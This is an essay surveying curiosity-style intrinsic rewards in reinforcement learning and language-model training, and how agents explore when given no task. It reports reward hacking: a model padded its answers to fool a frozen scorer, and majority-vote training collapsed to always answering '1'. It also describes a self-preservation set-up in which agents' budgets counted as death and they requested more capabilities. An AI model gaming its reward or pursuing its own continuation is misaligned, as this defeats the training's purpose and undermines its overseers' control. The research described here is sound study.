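A novelty bonus runs out as the agent collects it. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) describe how this can strand an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent explores half the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. Half the west maze is still new, but the path to it is now familiar and earns no bonus. The network has probably also forgotten the route, since training on new experience tends to overwrite old skills. They call this *detachment*. Restoring the bonus gradually would let the agent find its way back, but the cycle could then repeat.

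They also describe a second problem, *derailment*. Most agents take some random actions to try new things, and these can throw them off a long, precise route. If an agent acts at random on 1% of steps, it completes a 100-step route without a random action 37% of the time, and a 500-step route less than 1% of the time. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that the rate of random actions is hard to tune. A low rate makes returning easier, but the agent then explores little once it arrives.

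Go-Explore stores an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without random actions, and only then explores. To decide whether two situations are the same, it shrinks each frame of the game to a grey 11-by-8 image with a few levels of brightness. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points, compared with about 11,500 for the best agents with novelty bonuses. With extra information about the game, such as the player's position and room, it averaged 666,474.

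These scores show that remembering and returning works very well, but they are weaker evidence for Ecoffet and colleagues' hypothesis that detachment and derailment explain the earlier failures. Their agent also had an advantage during training, because it could reset the game to any saved situation and the game then behaved predictably.

In detachment, the agent follows the closest novelty, and the reward contains no information about what it has left behind. This is not reward hacking in the sense that firing a weapon is, because the agent has found no trick.

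### How a bonus changes the best policy

Suppose an agent moves between a workshop and a television room. Every step that ends in the workshop earns a real reward of 1, and the television room earns nothing. The agent discounts later rewards, as is usual in reinforcement learning, by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma = 0.9$. Staying in the workshop forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

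Adding a curiosity bonus of 2 for every step that ends in the television room makes staying there forever worth 20, so the best policy is to watch television and earn no real reward. A better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$:

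$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Let the television room have a potential of 2 and the workshop 0. Entering the television room earns $0.9 \times 2 - 0 = 1.8$. Each further step there costs 0.2, because $0.9 \times 2 - 2 = -0.2$, and leaving costs 2. For an agent that starts in the workshop, three plans are worth the following:

| Plan | Real reward only | With the plain bonus | With potential-based shaping |
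|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the workshop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate between the rooms | 4.7 | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Go to the television and stay | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The shaping reward makes the first step towards the television attractive, then takes back exactly what it gave. Over a whole run, all the potentials cancel except the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = -\phi(s_0)$$

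This total depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount without changing their ranking. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves the best policy in any environment of this kind.

Shaping's guarantee is useful only if the agent has a real reward as well as curiosity. If the workshop earned nothing, all three plans in the last column would be worth 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

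### Curiosity that resists the television

Potentials that depend only on the current state cannot express novelty, which depends on what the agent has already seen. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the idea by treating learning itself as a decision problem. In their model, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), the state consists of the agent's current situation $s_t$ and its whole history $h_t$. The value of that state has two parts:

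$$V^*(s_t, h_t) = V_I^*(s_t, h_t) + V_O^*(s_t, h_t)$$

The *value of opportunity*, $V_O^*$, is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. The *value of information*, $V_I^*$, is the extra reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or give up 5 units of reward to crawl to a nearby bush that has a one-in-ten chance of having better food. Even if the bush has no better food, the trip is informative, because the caterpillar can go back to the weed and never check the bush again.

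Television also adds to the agent's history, but nothing in it helps the agent earn more reward, so its value of information is zero. Prediction error rewards the agent for watching anyway. On this account, the noisy-TV problem is a case of reward hacking, because the agent collects the bonus without gaining the useful information the bonus was supposed to reward.

Lidayan and colleagues then define a potential over the history instead of the state:

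$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

They prove that such a bonus eventually does almost no harm if $\phi$ has an upper limit and never falls during training. Under these conditions, $\phi$ must at some point almost stop rising, which leaves the bonus too small to outweigh the real reward. Late enough in training, the policy that earns the most with the bonus also earns a real reward within any chosen margin of the best possible.

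Prediction error does not qualify, because it goes up and down. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two potentials. The state-based potential is the error of a *fixed* model in predicting the state's features. It attracts the agent to unfamiliar places but, like the television room above, gives no reward for staying. The history-based potential is the best accuracy the agent's world model has so far achieved on a fixed set of test cases. Watching static cannot keep raising that accuracy. Designers can replace the fixed model and the test cases from time to time, but only between episodes.

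Their larger experiment used a simpler bonus in the driving task *MountainCar*. A car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches a flag. When the researchers rewarded distance from the bottom of the valley, the car learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive, but the car learned no better than with no bonus. When they instead used the greatest distance *so far* as a potential over the history, the car reached the flag sooner and did not learn to avoid it. The theorems are about which policy is best, so designers still have to find a potential that helps the agent learn that policy.

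### Rewarding a language model for being sure

Developers usually train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which requires an answer key or an automatic check. In 2025, several groups replaced the answer key with a signal from the model itself. Like curiosity, this signal is an intrinsic reward, but it rewards the model for being sure rather than surprised.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called *self-certainty*. For an answer $o$ to a question $q$, it averages over the answer's tokens how far the model's next-token probabilities $p$ are from a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same chance:

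$$C(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

If there were only two possible tokens, a 50–50 split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more probable.

On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, training on self-certainty worked nearly as well as training on correct answers. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on correct answers. On a programming test that neither method had trained for, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct mathematics answers lowered it to 8.5%.

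In those runs, the model being trained also computed the score, so the scoring changed as the model did. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that training went wrong even when the score changed with the model. They tested self-certainty and two related measures, and showed under simplifying assumptions that all three push the model towards less varied output. The table gives accuracy on the 500 problems when they trained on self-certainty.

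| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, already trained to follow instructions | 63.6% | 62.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Qwen2.5-3B's early gain came mostly from formatting its answers correctly. At the start, 67 of its answers were in the wrong format, and 31 of those were otherwise correct. By step 20, only 3 were in the wrong format. Counting correct answers in any format, the model's total fell from 291 at the start to 289 at step 20 and 261 at step 40. (The paper's text gives 235 for step 40, but the entries in its table add up to 261.)

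Zhang and colleagues trace the later decline to words such as "but", "wait" and "however", where the model tends to be unsure what comes next. Avoiding these words raises the score, but a model also uses them when it checks its work. In one problem, Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by $x^2 - 1$. Before training, it found the right remainder, $-13x + 3$, but then kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training on one of the related measures, it answered correctly and stopped. After 80 steps, it made an addition error, did not check its work, and answered $-5x + 3$.

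Scores did not always decline. With the same measure, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on the 500 problems in 80 steps, although its score on a short, harder competition fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. The model that had already trained heavily on mathematics kept improving under self-certainty, perhaps because it needed to check its work less.

Zhao's and Zhang's groups disagree about whether training on self-certainty is stable, and the reason is not obvious from their set-ups. Both trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 problems, in batches of 128, with the same penalty for drifting from the original model. The stability that Zhao's group reports may therefore depend on other details of its training runs.

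### Rewarding agreement

Another way to train a model without an answer key is to reward the answer it gives most often. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem, then gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. This makes sense at first, because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

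At its peak, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it did about as well as training with an answer key. With the third set, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with an answer key kept improving. By step 1,200, the model trained without one was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem.

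Accuracy fell just as the reward jumped. If the model always answers 1, its 32 answers always agree, and it earns the maximum reward on every problem. This is much easier to learn than competition mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard problems bring on the collapse sooner for this reason, and one of their tests is consistent with this. When they trained the model only on the easiest third of the problems, the results were comparable to training with the answer key on all of them, and the model did not collapse within the time they allowed. They note that this could also be because the model soon agreed with itself about 90% of the time on easy problems, which left little reward to gain.

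Freezing the reward signal worked here, though it had failed for self-certainty. Before training, Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's most common answer to each problem, then trained on those answers. Training remained stable, and the results were comparable to the first method's peak. The difference is probably that a model can match a stored answer, even a wrong one, only by giving that answer, whereas a frozen scorer rates any text, so the model can learn to produce text that the scorer overrates.

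Collapse can take different forms. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares models' results on programming and general knowledge tests before and after collapse. Training on confidence concentrates the model's probability on a few tokens, which also affects other tasks. With majority voting, the model learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final box, but its reasoning stayed mostly orderly and its scores on other tasks hardly changed. This collapse is milder than the one in Shafayat's experiment, where the model produced incoherent text.

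Majority voting can also fail on individual problems, even if the model hasn't learned an exploit. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right one 30% and something else 10%. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common and increases its lead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proof that under such a reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

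An obvious countermeasure, borrowed from curiosity research, is to reward the model for keeping its answers varied. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that a bonus treating all answers alike brings their probabilities closer together but never changes their order. In the example, it might turn 60, 30 and 10% into 45, 32 and 23%. The model would still sample the right answer sometimes, so an outside check could find it, but the wrong answer would still win the vote.

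Newer methods are designed to detect when this goes wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one called TTRL-Guard, which checks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. Such safeguards make the model less likely to confirm its own mistakes, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers, so agreement alone can't show that a confident majority is wrong.

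## Does a language model agent have anything like curiosity?

A curious game-playing agent receives a reward for novelty, which changes how it acts. A deployed language model agent isn't curious in that sense, because it receives no such reward and its parameters stay fixed. It might still behave like a curious agent for other reasons, but only experiments can show whether it does. In the experiments so far, older models explored too little. At least one newer model explores thoroughly when told to, but several others often ignore surprising things that would help them.

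### What "be curious" changes

Telling an agent to be curious changes its prompt without adding a reward for novelty. Nachkov and colleagues wrote curiosity into their small agent's system prompt and found that the effect can be shallow. The agent looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck reading the same files in a loop. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next task, but it did not save the feedback, so the change did not last long.

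Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers should stop calling such agents curious. Schmidhuber, who proposed the early curiosity rewards, is one of the co-authors. In their view, a curious agent must:

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions;
- improve those predictions from what it observes during the task;
- choose actions because it expects to learn from them;
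- keep what it has learned after the observations have left its context window.

If nobody tells the agent what to investigate, it must also choose that for itself.

Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. It could think up many hypotheses, test them in any order and add the results to its context. They call this kind of exploration stochastic, meaning driven by chance. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses.

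A scaffold can supply the curiosity that a language model lacks. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system that keeps a list of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment behaves. It revises the list as results come in and picks actions whose outcomes the hypotheses predict badly, all without changing the model's parameters. Language models therefore don't rule out curiosity in an agent, but the usual scaffolds don't supply it.

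### What could carry over

An ordinary agent could still act curious out of habit. Training may have rewarded a coding model for reading a project's files before editing them, because this helped it solve more tasks. The habit would continue after training, but it might not depend on whether the files contain anything new.

The growing context could also matter, because it affects every later step even though it isn't a reward. After seeing a command fail three times, a model will usually predict another failure. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this *in-context learning* might count as predicting the environment and improving from observation. But they deny that it makes an agent choose actions in order to learn, and they note that the learning is lost when the text leaves the context.

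Amayuelas and colleagues' point about choosing actions is less secure than their point about memory, because training could have taught a model to pick informative actions through a calculation hidden inside the network. They concede that in such cases one can say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is weaker than their main claim that current agents do not explore curiously. They suggest tests that do not require looking inside the model. For instance, a researcher could offer an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one.

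A model's own judgement of what is interesting could be another substitute. Language models have learned from a lot of writing about what people find fascinating, and an agent may pick its next subject accordingly. Unlike a curiosity reward, this judgement need not fade as the agent becomes familiar with the subject. AutoDiscovery, a system that Amayuelas and colleagues also discuss, turns the model's judgement into a real reward. It records the model's confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and uses the size of the change to guide the search for the next hypothesis.

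Measuring curiosity from a model's words is difficult. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) used a language model to judge the curiosity of questions that other models asked users. The paper acknowledges that the judge may mistake uncertainty, elaboration or simply continuing the task for curiosity.

### Five buttons

The simplest test of exploration is the *multi-armed bandit*. A player repeatedly chooses one of several buttons, each of which gives a reward at its own unknown rate, and tries to collect as many rewards as possible. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave this game to GPT-4 and two weaker models. In the main version, one button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the other four did so 40% of the time.

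A *greedy* player tries each button once, then always presses the one with the best average. The best button has a 0.4 probability of paying nothing on its first press. The probability that at least one of the other four pays on its first press is $1 - 0.6^4$, or about 0.87. If both happen, the best button's average is 0 and another button's average will always stay above 0, so the greedy player never presses the best button again. This alone makes the player miss the best button in about 35% of games.

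A standard remedy, the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule, picks the button $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the button's average payout so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, $t$ is the total number of presses and $c$ is a constant. The second term grows slowly while the player ignores a button, so the player eventually tries every button again. This term resembles the visit-count bonus in curiosity research, except that it directly affects which button the player chooses instead of being added to the reward.

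GPT-4 behaved much like the greedy player. With a basic prompt and 500 presses, it abandoned the best button early and for good in more than 60% of runs. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint about the need to explore, a summary of each button's average in place of the raw history, and permission to reason step by step. The same prompt failed without the summary.

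Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why language models explore so little, using Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Given 50 presses, the two larger models tried on average only 65% of ten buttons, and the largest models tried 45% of twenty. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses.

The smallest model had a different fault. When one button filled the record of past presses, the model kept pressing it up to 96% of the time, however small the reward. The context, rather than any reward, clearly shaped the agent's next step and pushed it away from novelty.

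Schmied and colleagues found that the largest model usually failed to press the right button even after identifying it. They had the model calculate the upper confidence bound (UCB) values before each press. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but pressed it in only 21% of those cases. In another 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

They also trained models on the game. Adding a reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, so language models do respond to a novelty reward when trained with one.

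### Combining elements

Bandit tasks offer little to discover. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares language models with human players on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, human players found 42 elements on average. GPT-4o found 35, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177.

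Pan and colleagues compared two possible reasons for picking an element: uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has seldom used, and *empowerment*, the number of further discoveries an element opens up. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. People weighed both reasons, but the models other than o1 relied mainly on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight.

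The uncertainty measure's influence looks a little like curiosity because the measure is close to a visit-count bonus. However, that influence grew at higher temperatures, so part of it may come from token sampling.

Pan and colleagues found that the larger Llama model represented uncertainty most strongly in its second layer and empowerment only in its seventy-second. They suggest that the model chooses before it has worked out what the choice would lead to. The success of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, fits this explanation, but o1 may also have remembered some recipes for the game, which are easy to find online.

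### Newer models

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on three tasks that contain traps. In one task the model looks for the highest point of a hidden landscape that has several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another it searches a tree where the branches that look good at first lead nowhere. In the third it sets 15 true-or-false switches, and most of the score depends on a particular combination of four. The table gives GPT-5's average scores with 48 guesses, as a share of the maximum. The simple rule is a few lines of code that search widely and then concentrate on the best results.

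| Task | GPT-5, one run | GPT-5, best of four short runs | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Switches | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The four short runs had 12 guesses each, for the same total as the single long run. An ideal player would gain nothing from the split, because it could make the same guesses in a single run. GPT-5's large gain on the tree suggests that the model kept following a promising branch once one appeared in its context.

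JafariRaviz and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably understates what it can do. But more reasoning did not reliably help. The smaller GPT-5 mini scored 0.77 on the landscape with minimal reasoning and 0.58 with medium reasoning, so too little reasoning can't be the only problem.

These models had a score to maximise, whereas *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a vaguer goal. It placed them in three simulated worlds described in text (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) with no task, and told them to explore freely and gather useful information for up to 100 steps. Ye and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a list of places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovered. For two models, they also measured coverage after training on rewards for completing tasks.

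| Model | Average coverage | After training on task rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | not tested |

The small models often went in loops or stopped early. Claude Opus 4.5 explored nearly everything, and when Ye and colleagues gave its notes to a small model, that model's task completion rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. A capable agent can evidently explore well when asked, but this doesn't show a preference for novelty, because the agent was following an instruction and could have worked through each world methodically.

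The last column is more informative about where exploration comes from. Training on task rewards made these agents explore less, but in Schmied and colleagues' experiments, training a small model on bandit rewards raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. This is probably because a bandit player has to explore to get more reward, while an agent that already knows how to finish a household task does not. Exploration in these models looks like a habit that training strengthens when exploring increases reward.

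Even recent agents may need to be pushed to explore. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that ran real experiments on open research questions, using hundreds of GPU hours (a measure of computing time on specialised chips). In trial runs, the agents had settled on an approach too soon, so the researchers barred them from writing a paper for the first 48 hours unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

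### Surprises that agents ignore

An agent drawn to surprise should stop when it meets something unexpected. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving complete task solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. In a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution file in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%.

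The agents seem to have overlooked the solutions, rather than avoided them because they suspected a trap or regarded copying as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after they saw a solution and did not use it. That reasoning generally did not mention the solution. More reasoning also raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution file in the command-line tasks from 11% to 37%. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the user's prompt.

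Habit explains these results fairly well. Agents were less likely to look at a solution file when they had a dedicated tool for editing code, perhaps because they went straight to editing. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solution less often than one trained on a broader mix, in 3.7% of runs compared with 6.3%. But all these agents had a task to finish, and an agent without one might have been more attentive.

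### A television for language models

Studies of irrelevant or random material have mostly measured whether it disrupts an agent's work. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), most models coped well with pop-up windows presented as text, although earlier agents that viewed the screen as an image were easily distracted. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that an agent's output normally becomes more predictable as a task proceeds, but unreliable tools keep it uncertain from the middle onwards.

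False feedback can sometimes help an agent succeed. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), GPT-4o tried to open a simulated puzzle box, using software that sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done. It succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all the reports were accurate. Its success rate peaked when 40% of the reports were false, then declined as that share rose. The false reports may have made the model stop repeating actions that weren't working. The exact peak is uncertain because there were only 30 trials at each noise level.

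None of these experiments offered agents a source of noise that they were free to watch or leave, as Burda and colleagues did with the television in their maze. Nobody appears to have published such a test for language model agents, but it would be easy to run. An agent could have 200 tool calls, an instruction to explore, and four commands with equally plain names and equally long outputs:

- one prints new random text at every call;
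- one prints the same page every time;
- one answers queries according to a hidden rule that the agent could work out;
- one opens the next document in a large, varied collection.

The researcher would track how the agent divides its calls over time. An agent drawn to unpredictability will keep asking for random text, while one drawn to learning will study the hidden rule until it can predict the answers and then move on. An agent might also have a sensible reason to keep asking for random text if it suspects the text is a code, so the researcher should tell half the agents that the text is random.

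Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that an agent triggers from noise that occurs whatever the agent does. A second version could therefore add random text to the output of every command and record whether agents stop to examine it.

### Five predictions

The first four predictions below assume that language model agents resemble curiosity-trained ones when their goals are vague, and the last assumes that default tendencies determine what the language model agents do. The predictions are inferences from the research described so far, and none of the studies tested them in this form.

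1. *Agents dwell on unpredictable inputs*, such as live feeds, random generators or noisy logs. A reward for prediction error never runs out there. The ignored solutions count somewhat against this, since those agents passed over something unexpected even when it was useful.

2. *Agents multiply variations they can produce at will.* Curious agents in mazes fired their weapons until the ammunition ran out, and a language model can write versions of a poem or a script for as long as it runs. Since writing text is also what it does by habit, endless variations suggest curiosity only if the agent had other new material within reach.

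3. *Agents adopt a proxy measure and push it up.* Agents trained on novelty or on their own confidence raised the score without achieving its purpose. Developers also train language models on tasks with scores, so default tendencies lead to the same prediction. Finding this pattern would not settle which explanation is right.

4. *A curious agent leaves what it has mastered, so repetition counts against curiosity.* Curious game-playing agents avoided dying because it sent them back to familiar ground. An agent that keeps redoing a finished task is behaving differently, provided the record of its earlier work is still in its context. If the record has gone, the agent may simply have no way to know that it is repeating itself. Returning to a source of noise is an exception, because no agent can master noise.

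5. *If default tendencies rule, the same model makes the same kind of choice whatever is new around it, and different models choose differently.* A researcher could test this by changing what is new while keeping the model and prompt fixed, and then changing only the model. Models do already differ in how they search. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), where agents look for the item that a conversation refers to, several stopped finding anything new after a few tool calls, while Gemini 3 Flash searched more widely and for longer. Such differences may reflect ability, so the better evidence would be equally capable models that, at an ordinary temperature, reliably choose different subjects.

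## What do agents do when told to do whatever they want?

An agent with no task has little to guide it except its default tendencies, the rest of its prompt and whatever it finds in its environment. In three small experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents settled into a few kinds of activity, and the kind depended heavily on the model. In a much larger experiment, published in November 2026, most agents read the same files repeatedly and produced nothing.

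### Eighteen runs without a task

In a 2025 experiment, Szeider told agents they could do what they wanted for ten cycles (Szeider 2026, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*). The six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. The agents could write notes to themselves, but they could not browse the web or run code, and the operator replied only when an agent sent a question. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups.

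| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Only Grok appeared in all three groups. In one run it built a framework for simulating emotions. Like the other projects, this existed only as text, because the agents could not run programs. GPT-5 and o3 organized their projects as engineers would, with requirements, schedules and version numbers. They sent the operator an average of 1.3 messages per run, while the agents in the other two groups sent more than six.

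In another run, Grok conducted experiments on creativity. Agents in this group wrote hypotheses about themselves, for example about whether they could surprise themselves, and tried to test them. Some stopped using one of their tools to see what difference it made.

For example, in the first cycle of one philosophical Opus run, the agent described itself as "simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter" and decided to study the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. It applied the puzzle to itself, then moved on to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and produce complicated moving patterns. Next it turned to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a theory of consciousness, chaos theory and the biological idea that each species perceives its own version of the world. By the tenth cycle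 it was writing about how limits give things meaning.

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences between models. If these 18 outcomes were assigned to the six models at random, three or more models would have three matching runs only about 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful because Szeider used low temperatures, and the phrase about the experiment and the experimenter appeared in more than one Opus run.

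### What the set-up contributed

The prompt mentions continuous exploration, which favours activities that can go on indefinitely, but the set-up gave the agents little to explore. They had only notes and messages to work with, so they could write plans or write about their own situation, the only subject at hand. A model that philosophised in this set-up might have written software if it had been able to run any.

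The operator influenced the content too. When the Opus agent linked Gödel's theorems to its own nature, the operator challenged the connection, and the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. Later, the agent asked what would count as winning their exchange. The operator answered that the game could not be infinite because the operator was mortal, and the agent's closing thoughts about limits came from that reply.

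Szeider checked this influence by repeating all 18 runs with messages to the operator switched off. Every run that had been a self-experiment turned into project-building or philosophising, so self-experiments apparently needed a conversation partner to keep them going. When the six models sorted the transcripts, their labels matched Szeider's 97.6% of the time for project-building and 85.7% for philosophising, but only 45.8% for self-experiments, which they often labelled as philosophising. This makes the contrast between builders and philosophers the more solid result.

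None of this makes the philosophical runs evidence about what the models experience. Szeider had all six models rate every run for signs of experience, from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human). The same run could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. Grok gave its own runs a 1 and Sonnet's runs an average of 9.3. A follow-up, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), had agents rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One of the tools did nothing, but its description mentioned relief, and that changed how the models described their own states.

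### Requests for more capabilities

No agent in Szeider's original 18 runs asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue past the end of the session. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents spent ten cycles taking notes, so they had little use for extra capabilities and few obstacles to complain about.

Agents did request new capabilities in a longer experiment, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. The researchers added tools and other software during the run, often because the agents had requested them. But they had built the system to encourage agents to keep themselves going. Each agent had a monthly budget, and running out counted as death. The researchers had also removed a standing instruction against self-preservation and set up a background process to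 look for missing skills and ask a human for anything it could not build itself. The requests therefore don't show that agents want more capabilities by default, but they do show that agents like Szeider's, which made no requests, may start making them if they run for longer, face real obstacles and have a reason to overcome them.

### A clean computer

Szeider's agents could only write text, but Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, gave a single agent a working computer and told it to decide for itself what to do. For 42 rounds, the agent chose a goal, carried it out and restarted, looking at what the last round had left behind before choosing again.

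Claude built the Game of Life and kept adding display modes, rules and mechanisms. The Opus agent had turned to the same simulation in its second to fourth cycles. Codex built a to-do app, a standard first project in programming tutorials. Ou restarted the experiment several times on a fresh machine, and each model chose the same project every time, though Claude sometimes wrote in C or Go instead of its usual Python.

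Both projects had become unmaintainable by the end. Claude had put everything into one file tens of thousands of lines long. Codex had split its app into a separate front end and back end at the start, and the connections between the parts became impossible to follow. Bugs built up in both, and neither had much documentation.

The loop probably contributed to this. Ou describes how it works in *ralph*, a public code repository under the username changkun. In each round, the agent picks one concrete next step and implements it, then the software saves the result and starts the next round. A person can limit the number of rounds, but the single-agent version has no separate check on quality, and nothing in the description lets the agent decide that the project is finished. An agent that must always take another step will tend to produce a bloated program, whatever its preferences.

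Counting all 42 rounds also overstates how often the agent independently chose the Game of Life. After the first round, it found a half-built simulation on the machine, and continuing it was the obvious next step. Only the restarts are independent choices, and Ou doesn't say how many there were. The post also omits the exact prompt and the model versions, and Ou acknowledges not controlling the temperature. Ou also points out that providing a computer with a terminal and a file system already steers the agent toward writing code.

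Ou ran the two models through Claude Code and Codex, which have different scaffolds and standing instructions. The difference between a simulation and a to-do app may come partly from those instructions. Running both models in the same scaffold would test this.

### The 80/20 rule

Ou then compared giving Claude complete freedom with giving it a guideline to spend about 80% of its effort consolidating existing work and 20% exploring new possibilities. Both versions of the experiment started from the same point and ran for the same number of rounds.

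The unguided agent added a new way to display the simulation in one round, a new way to interact with it in the next, and a statistics panel after that, but developed none of them far. The guided agent stayed with the mathematics of cellular automata, the family of grid-based systems that includes Conway's Game of Life. It moved from Conway's rules to more complex variants and then to simulations in continuous space.

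The experiment can't establish Ou's conclusion that a rhythm between exploring and consolidating matters more than the amount of either. An agent that spends most of its effort on existing work, as instructed, will develop that work further with or without a rhythm. A third version that told the agent to consolidate without mentioning exploration would help separate the two explanations. Ou reports a single project for each condition, judged by reading what the agents built, so chance could account for some of the difference. The post doesn't report whether the guided agent's code was easier to maintain, which an owner would most want to know. Still, one sentence of guidance that named no goal apparently changed the direction of a whole project.

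### A small model that sets its own tasks

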